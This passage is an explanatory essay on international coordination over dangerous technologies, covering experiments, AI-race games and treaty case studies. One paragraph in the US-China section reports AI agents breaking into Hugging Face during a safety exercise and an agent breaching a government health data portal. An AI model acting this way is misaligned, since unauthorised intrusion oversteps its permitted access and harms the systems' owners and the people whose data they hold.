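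Warnings might narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such warnings with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used Milinski and colleagues' game but added two rounds of proposals and pledges. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or $108–132.

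To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted how many of the ten in each condition gave at least $120. Nine did when they knew the threshold, and three when they didn't. The wide warning raised this only to four. The narrow one raised it to seven, but with so few groups, the difference between three and seven could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the narrow warning increased contributions in the second half of the game. Even so, only two of the groups that received it gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. That would have cost each player $22, only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

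The three-in-ten figure understates how well the players cooperated. Reaching $240 would have taken all the money they had, so even a perfectly united group would have accepted some risk. By the paper's calculation, the best total contribution for the group was about $107, which leaves a 56% chance of disaster. The groups gave $101 on average, so uncertainty in this game made the problem harder to solve but did not make people much more selfish. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players did fail to cooperate, because they could afford complete safety and it was worth buying.

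Governments can also agree on a threshold they choose themselves. In 2009 they chose to limit warming to 2°C, but Hurlstone and colleagues note that no scientific finding places the danger exactly there, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. A limit on the size of an arsenal or the computing power used to train an AI system would be similarly arbitrary. Crossing it would not cause a sudden catastrophe, so states would have to penalize violations themselves.

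### One player sets the temperature for everyone

In the games so far, the danger is that players do too little. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight poses the opposite problem, because it is cheap enough for one country to do more than the others want. The unilateralist's curse described this as a mistake by the most optimistic country, but it can also happen when nobody is mistaken and countries prefer different temperatures. Economists call this "free-driving", because the country that wants the most cooling decides for everyone.

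Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this with 144 students in Bologna. The students played in teams of two that had to agree on each decision, as a very simple imitation of a government. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team preferred a total of 2, 6 or 10 units of "production", which stood for cooling. If G is the total that all teams produce, G* the total a team prefers and g its own production, the team earns

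150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|

in each round. One more unit costs a team 4 and gains it 10 if the total is still below the level it prefers. Teams that want 10 units should therefore keep producing until the total reaches 10. In a group of six teams, two of each kind, the total that maximises everyone's combined earnings is 6.

The average total was 9.8. The teams that wanted the most cooling did 86% of the work and earned 65% more than those that wanted the least. Combined earnings were 82% of the best possible amount.

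In half of the sessions, teams could also undo one another's cooling by producing negative amounts. In theory, this brings the total down to 6 but wastes so much effort that combined earnings fall to 67% of the best possible. In the experiment, they fell to 34%. The average total was almost exactly 6, but it varied widely from round to round. It was zero or less in 23% of cases, 15 or more in 16%, and exactly 6 in only 4.4%. Every kind of team earned less than it did without this power, including those in the middle, whose earnings fell from 109 to 67. The earnings of teams that wanted the most cooling fell from 115 to 23.

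Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams held back from extreme amounts to avoid escalation. The teams couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't predict how far the others would go and kept over- or undercorrecting. These swings cost twice as much as the escalation that the teams were apparently trying to avoid.

The number of deciders mattered mainly when teams could undo one another's work. The total then sometimes fell outside the range that any team wanted. This happened 26% of the time in groups of two and 52% of the time in groups of six. When teams couldn't undo one another's work, the figures were 16% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The teams always played in groups of two first, but practice reduced the swings, so the order of play probably doesn't explain why larger groups did worse.

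The same researchers also tested two ways of coordinating. In theory, teams that want less cooling can pay the others to stop. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing climate geoengineering*, found that such payments helped only a little, especially when many teams were involved. A structured framework worked better than separate deals between pairs. In the working-paper version, Abatayo, Casari and Ghidoni called this framework a treaty and described the improvement as moderate. They added that the treaty gave players fewer options to consider, so part of the benefit may have come from simplicity.

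Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what a treaty adds when one actor can overshoot for all. The gain was limited partly because free-driving had cost the groups only about a fifth of what they could have earned, whereas the power to undo one another's work cost them about two thirds.

### An AI race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.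 The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

A winner that had played unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 60% or 90%. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum was 90%, and expected a separate test of people's taste for gambling to predict who would take risks.

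Neither expectation held up. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels, and their taste for gambling did not predict their choices. One possible reason is that a little unsafe play was tempting at either level. Against a rival who always plays safe for nine rounds, a single unsafe round is enough to win, and it carries a setback risk of only 7% or 10%, depending on the level. But if both players play unsafe every round, they tie and both do badly. Over nine rounds, each could expect 27 points if the maximum risk was 60% and 7 if it was 90%, compared with 59 if both always played safe.

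Fernández Domingos and Han later added a third treatment with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this rate, because they recruited for the three treatments one after another instead of assigning people at random. About 69% of the players in the 10% treatment were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments after the first round were not statistically significant when nationality and other characteristics were taken into account.

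The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. The link with the rival's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others.

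The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. When both had just played unsafe, the estimates suggested that the leader was instead slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

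Most importantly for judging the value of coordination, the experiment didn't vary competition. Every player had a rival, and no pair could talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. The experiment therefore shows how people behave within a race but not how much safer they would be without one. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas disasters in the race models hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns next. Comparing pairs that could make an enforceable agreement with pairs that could not would come much closer to measuring the effect of coordination.

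### Role-played AI races

Role-playing games allow for diplomacy, espionage and war, but the experimenter gives up most control. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort among possible advances in AI and take up to two political actions of any kind, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

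*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Companies almost always raced when research was public, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. Teams routinely stole one another's research, and some signed agreements to stop but carried on in secret. The players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used force to keep the other from deploying its AI.

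Many games ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed because the players had run out of time. When players reached a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and then agreed on strict verification. The facilitators came to think that an agreement would have to guarantee that democratic and non-democratic governments could both keep their systems.

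These observations are much weaker evidence than the experiments. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper rarely reports how often anything happened. Nobody assigned some games to have more coordination than others. Some of the findings also result from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that governments usually fail to keep up with companies, but they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The game is more useful for showing how an agreement might fail, for example because negotiators start too late, than for estimating how often agreements would fail.

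### From students to governments

Most participants in these studies were students, or strangers playing online for a few pounds. The players in Australia earned about $20 on average, and those in Bologna about €20. A government that misjudges a dangerous technology could lose its country. It also has months to decide and expert advisers to consult, and it must satisfy voters or generals. Many players of Intelligence Rising worked on AI or were training to do so, which makes them more like real decision-makers, but they had nothing at stake outside the game.

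*The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, a note by EIEE, a European institute for environmental economics, quotes one of the geoengineering researchers comparing such experiments to wind tunnels, where engineers look for faults in a new aircraft before anyone flies it. The comparison seems fair. If rules fail among twelve students who understand them perfectly and have no reason to hate one another, governments should hesitate to rely on them. Success in the laboratory is less informative, because real conditions are harder.

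The largest difference between the game and relations among states is verification. In Hurlstone and colleagues' game, the screen showed every player's contribution after every round, next to what that player had pledged, so nobody could hide cheating and checking took no effort. Inspections between states are expensive and can expose military secrets. The software also enforced the rules, so nobody could leave the game, refuse to pay or dispute the final total.

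Communication in the laboratory is closer to ordinary diplomacy, because the pledges are public and non-binding, like many that governments make. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that when players don't know the threshold, they tend to pledge less than they propose for the group and then give less than they pledged, much as countries have done in climate negotiations. But laboratory players usually exchange a few numbers or messages under false names and never meet again. Governments can negotiate for years and offer concessions on other matters, and they risk their reputations if they break a promise. These differences could make real agreements stronger than laboratory ones, even though real cheating is much easier to hide.

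## What treaties have done to dangerous technologies

A treaty increases coordination among states on one subject at a known date, so researchers can compare members with non-members, or the years before the treaty with the years after. The governments they study had real weapons and money at stake. But neither comparison directly measures the treaty's effect, because governments choose which treaties to sign.

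### Promising what one already meant to do

Suppose a hundred states consider a treaty banning a weapon that only ten of them want. The other ninety sign. Two of the ten also sign, hoping to build the weapon in secret, and the remaining eight stay out. All ten then build it. The treaty has changed nothing, even though only about 2% of members end up with the weapon, compared with 100% of non-members.

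In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used this problem, known as selection, to question the hopeful view that clear rules and technical help matter more than penalties. Other researchers had reached that view after observing that states keep most of their agreements although hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. Governments can keep nearly all their promises by promising little, just as an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly by choosing easier pieces.

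A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In one numerical example, two countries each charge a tariff of 100% and can agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other goes back to its old tariff for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% reduction. Longer punishments can sustain larger reductions, but even a permanent return to the old tariffs can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. These figures are based on invented preferences, but the pattern holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement.

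The early nuclear agreements between the superpowers required little of either side. An interim agreement in 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, and allowed more missiles on submarines. Downs and colleagues calculate that the next agreement, in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. The START treaty of 1991 required cuts of about 30% in missiles and bombers and about 40% in warheads. But the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, so the arms race of the 1980s is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty.

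What happens after a treaty ends can also help show whether it had an effect. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump had declined President Putin's proposal to keep its central limits for another year, and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China. If both arsenals now grow well past the old limits, the treaty was probably holding them down, though the evidence would be weak because China's build-up gives the United States a separate reason to want more weapons.

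### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative study of what multilateral treaties had achieved. They found 224 studies among about 24,000 records and could combine the results of 82, which covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. Some treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

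In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions and expulsion were the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier added that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. This may be because trade agreements partly enforce themselves, since a government can answer a rival's tariff with one of its own. Retaliating in kind would not be sensible if a neighbour built an anthrax factory.

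The review doesn't show that security treaties are useless. It converts each result to a Z-statistic, the size of an effect divided by the uncertainty about it. A treaty that halved the chance of a nuclear war would score close to zero on that outcome, because there have been too few nuclear wars to measure any change. The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out START and the other agreements between the superpowers.

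Selection affects the findings on treaty design too. Governments choose whether to accept enforcement, and they may accept it mainly where they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties had larger effects when researchers measured them at the time of signing than when they later became law. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign when they were already about to change their policies.

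*Our WMD treaties are working* examines agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons individually and reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that they have curbed the spread and use of these weapons, though some more than others. Studying individual cases allows a closer look at what states would have done without a treaty, which differs greatly between ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

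### The ozone layer in a world without a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later amended the treaty to end production.

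Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In that world, 17% of the 1980 ozone layer would have disappeared by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics would have stayed fairly stable until about 2053, then fallen almost to zero within five years as the air there became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in the northern summer.

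*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) accounts for the damage to plants that the treaty prevented. Extra ultraviolet light stunts plants, so they absorb less carbon dioxide. Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, enough to warm the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts their direct effect at 1.7°C, for a total of about 2.5°C.

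The ozone layer is recovering. A 2022 scientific assessment, cited in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, forecasts that ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere.

The gap between the real and simulated worlds reflects the effect of all regulation, so it overstates the effect of the treaty. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 would have multiplied production tenfold by 2065, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let skin cancer rise for decades without acting. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Downs and colleagues cite two analyses from 1994, one by Scott Barrett, which suggest that the protocol mostly formalized reductions that polluters were ready to make anyway. Most of the early cuts came before the treaty was in force.

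However, separate national bans might only have postponed the damage. If countries with 70% of world production had given up CFCs on their own while production elsewhere grew by 3% a year, total production would have returned to its old level after 41 years. The 1994 analyses also came too early to judge the later amendments, which went much further than the original treaty. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a factory owner could not move production to one of them and sell to members. Barrett later gave these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. The protocol also gained a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

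The Montreal Protocol has survived at least one serious violation. Production of the chemical CFC-11 should have ended worldwide in 2010, but emissions rose between 2012 and 2017. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, said new, unreported production may have caused the rise. Science News reported that scientists traced about half of the illegal emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply between 2018 and 2019, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline. CFCs are much easier to control than most weapons because scientists can detect cheating, as they did here, by sampling air that blows across borders, without entering a factory or asking anyone's permission.

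### The nuclear states that never appeared

John F. Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the prospect of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. At the end of 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had almost certainly built a bomb without announcing it. Today there are nine. Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon promised to work towards disarmament, and the others promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

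The treaty may not explain the difference, because Kennedy had also overestimated proliferation before there was a treaty against it. In a debate during the 1960 election campaign, he said that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By then five had tested a weapon. That forecast was two to four times too high, compared with two to three times for his later one, when there was a treaty. By "capacity" he may have meant the ability to build a bomb rather than having one, which would make the first forecast less wrong. But many states that could build a bomb have decided not to, and the treaty can't explain the decisions that came before it.

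*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has managed to make nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, as we would expect if states that wanted nuclear weapons stayed out. Iraq did join, and it still came close to building a bomb in secret before the Gulf War of 1991.

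Supporters of the treaty think it works partly by giving states information about one another's programmes, which makes cheating riskier and reduces the fear that a neighbour is secretly building a bomb. Domestic politics may help too, for example if a government has to explain to its voters why it broke a promise.

In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to join them, then compared states with similar willingness. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members. But a government may readily join treaties on other subjects and still want nuclear weapons, so the correction probably misses some of the selection.

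Fuhrmann and Lupu also compiled the conflicting results of thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. Nearly every state is now a member, so there are very few outsiders to compare with, and several of those stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

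American protection, cost and American pressure may also explain why so few states built the bomb. West Germany and Japan had less need for weapons of their own because the United States protected them. Sweden worked on a bomb for years before giving it up in the 1960s, partly because it would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, and the United States threatened to reconsider its military support if the work continued.

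South Korea shows why the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to separate from that of alliances. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. American threats probably mattered more than the treaty, but the treaty gave American officials a specific commitment to demand and gave inspectors the right to check compliance afterwards. A statistical estimate that controls for American influence therefore leaves out some of the treaty's effect, while one that doesn't wrongly includes the effect of American threats. The treaty probably prevented some states from building nuclear weapons, but far fewer than Kennedy's forecasts would imply.

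### The ban that hid an expansion

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required more of its members than almost any earlier arms agreement. They promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they had, but the treaty gave no one the right to inspect. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

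The American side of the bargain was another example of selection. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage poorer states to develop biological weapons as a cheaper alternative. Britain had given up its offensive work even earlier.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days if war came. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military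 laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the laboratory, and Russia's president did not admit to the programme until 1992.

We can't tell how large the Soviet biological weapons programme would have been without the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme dated from the 1920s, and advances in genetic engineering gave Soviet scientists a reason to ask for more money with or without a treaty. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. But the convention may have made things worse. If other states kept their promise, a secret Soviet arsenal would face fewer rivals and weaker defences. The convention also gave the Soviet government a reason to disguise its laboratories as civilian ones, which made them harder to find. It may have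 kept other states from starting programmes, but nobody knows how many would have done so if biological weapons had remained legal.

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous pathogen and looks much like any other laboratory. They also said that inspections could expose secret work on defences and drug companies' trade secrets.

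The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, does allow inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Part of this would have happened without the treaty, since the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985. Syria joined in 2013 but declared only part of its stock and used chemical weapons again. Inspectors could still document what Syria had left out, which no one had been able to do at Sverdlovsk.

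### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. A group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer considered how to keep other countries from building their own. They decided that inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a power station and a bomb programme need much of the same material and equipment. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants instead. This would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules.

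Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishments for states that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each order put most of the risk on one side, since the American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check anything. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union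 and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block the plan with its veto in the Security Council. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The plan was probably the deepest arms agreement that any government has seriously proposed, measured against what happened next. The world's stock of warheads reached about 70,000 in 1986, and under the plan it would have been zero. But the plan's expected benefit also depended on the chance that other governments would accept it, and many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The plan might also have failed later if a government had seized the plants on its own soil. Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no government could gain too much by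 doing this.

The Soviet Union also had a more ordinary reason to refuse. Inspectors with access to every mine and large factory would have given American officers much better information about bombing targets. The country was closed, and in the late 1940s those officers planned bombing raids partly from old German aerial photographs.

### When inspectors also find targets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating would also show the other side what to attack. An arms race costs both sides money, so some agreement should usually leave both better off. Without that risk, a state could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why states don't reach an agreement, by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

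In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. If we ignore the small discount on the near future, the first will keep an agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it in that period. S is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is the most the other state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state is with the new weapon than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of one period of secret work.

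Suppose that S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and a secret programme has a 5% chance of succeeding each period. The right-hand side is then 2, and the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 16%. If the programme has a 10% chance of success, the required chance of detection rises to 44%, because others need to watch a state more closely when it could build the weapon faster.

Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify an agreement. If not, the first state has to allow inspections, and the risk of revealing too much sets an upper limit on τ, the chance of detection. Suppose that any arrangement with more than a 30% chance of detection would reveal so much that the other state would prefer to attack. An agreement on the slower weapon is then possible, because it needs only a 16% chance. The faster weapon needs at least 44%, which is above the limit, so no agreement on it is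 possible.

How much inspections reveal depends on where inspectors have to go. Verifying a ban on making plutonium or enriched uranium requires visits to a few large plants. If states could make these materials but not put them into bombs, inspectors would have to search many military bases for work that is small, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A country with a free press and privately owned plants also has less to lose from inspections than a dictatorship that hides the condition of its army and economy.

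Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued, and the United States invaded in 2003. Both governments would have done better with an agreement that let inspectors prove the weapons were gone.

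Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would have revealed weaknesses, while France refused to disarm without inspections of Germany. The powers limited only their warships, in a treaty signed in Washington in 1922. Coe and Vaynman say spies could reliably count warships. Downs and colleagues describe the treaty as ambitious and full of violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. They also list the battleship *Yamato* as a violation, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Both accounts may be right, since spies could count ships more easily than they could determine their weight.

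The two papers disagree more seriously about what happens after someone detects a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach an agreement if inspections don't endanger the state that accepts them, because the other side responds as soon as it sees cheating. Downs and colleagues cite evidence that American officials knew or suspected some of the naval violations but did little about them for domestic political reasons. The world responded no more effectively to North Korea's false plutonium figures. The prospect of detection therefore doesn't deter a government that expects nobody to respond.

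This may also explain why Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement helped but transparency did not. They studied only treaties that exist, and states had presumably refused to sign many others because the inspections were too dangerous. Secrecy can be the main obstacle to reaching an agreement even if existing agreements fail mainly because enforcement is weak.

### The United States and China on AI

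In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments agreed to no limits on what they or their companies may develop.

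The United States and China planned to meet again by November, around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected little from that meeting and would consider it a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the September agreement might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

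This arrangement is shallower than every treaty described above, because neither government has to give up anything it planned to do. Both will probably comply, but that would be little evidence that they would keep a more demanding agreement. The nearest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It removed no weapons, but it gave the two leaders a faster way to clear up a misunderstanding. An AI channel could similarly lower the chance that one country mistakes the other's accident for an attack, but it would not slow a race or make the systems themselves safer.

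There is some need for such a channel. According to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent from an American laboratory shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it to.

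Shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole that same year, which gave negotiators a reason to go further, and the Montreal Protocol set limits in 1987. A frightening accident could similarly lead governments to strengthen a shallow agreement on AI. But limits on AI may be harder to agree on, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs and there is no substitute for the most capable AI.

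Limits on AI would also be harder to check than limits on CFCs. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a more dangerous model or serving customers. An inspector who could find out might also learn a company's trade secrets or an army's plans. In Gan's model of a pause between the two countries, the agreement expires after about a year and a half, mainly because monitoring is expensive. A strict ban without monitoring would be easier to negotiate, but one side could keep its promise while the other secretly expanded its work, as happened under the Biological Weapons Convention.

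Even the incident channel raises a small version of this problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning about a runaway agent would have to describe what the agent can do, and the other side's military would like to have that information. Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about an accident it doesn't know about.

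## Political fragmentation and the pace of invention

Treaties usually deal with existing technologies, but coordination among states may also affect how soon the next one arrives, and so how long people have to prepare for it. Many historians think a divided world invents faster, because rival rulers compete for talent and none of them can stop an idea everywhere. Many economists think it invents more slowly, because knowledge spreads through trade and travel, which hostile states restrict. To test either view, researchers need a way to measure how divided the world is.

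### Measuring how divided the world is

The most widely used measure comes from votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, place each country on a line according to its position towards the US-led international order. Their model gives every resolution two cut-off points on the line. Countries beyond one point vote yes, those beyond the other vote no, and those in between abstain. Resolutions that divide countries cleanly count for more than those on which the votes look random. The distance between two countries on the line shows how much their foreign policies differ.

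Airaudo, De Soyres and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation*, turn these distances into a score for how each country leans between the two largest powers:

(distance from China − distance from the US) / (distance from China + distance from the US)

A country scores 1 if it votes exactly like the United States and −1 if it votes exactly like China. If the United States is at 3 on the line and China is at −1, a country at 2 scores 0.5.

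Many countries, especially rich ones, moved towards the United States on this measure between 2021 and 2023. In 2025 the United States moved away from nearly every other country. Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026) compares votes on recurring resolutions. The United States changed its vote on 12 of them in 2025, more than in any previous year, while 104 other countries changed none of their votes. Many of the US changes concerned nuclear arms control, aid or human rights.

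UN votes are a poor guide to cooperation on dangerous technologies. Coggins, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated*, describe recorded votes as political signals more than acts of government. They point out that the General Assembly adopts 70 to 80% of its resolutions by consensus, without a recorded vote, and that nearly a quarter of recorded votes since the Cold War have concerned Israel and the Palestinians. The data label each resolution by subject, so researchers could calculate governments' positions from votes on nuclear weapons and disarmament alone. That measure would be more relevant, but it would still capture governments' public positions rather than the access they give inspectors.

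In *Are We Fragmented Yet?*, Fernández-Villaverde, Mineyama and Song (2024) combine 16 indicators of trade, finance, politics and the movement of people and ideas, including tariffs, foreign investment, patents, sanctions and wars. They assume that a single hidden quantity, fragmentation, moves all 16 up or down together, and they estimate its path from the data. Estimated fragmentation stayed roughly level from 1975 until the early 1990s, fell as the Soviet bloc opened up and China joined world trade, and has risen since the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It reached the highest levels in the series after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

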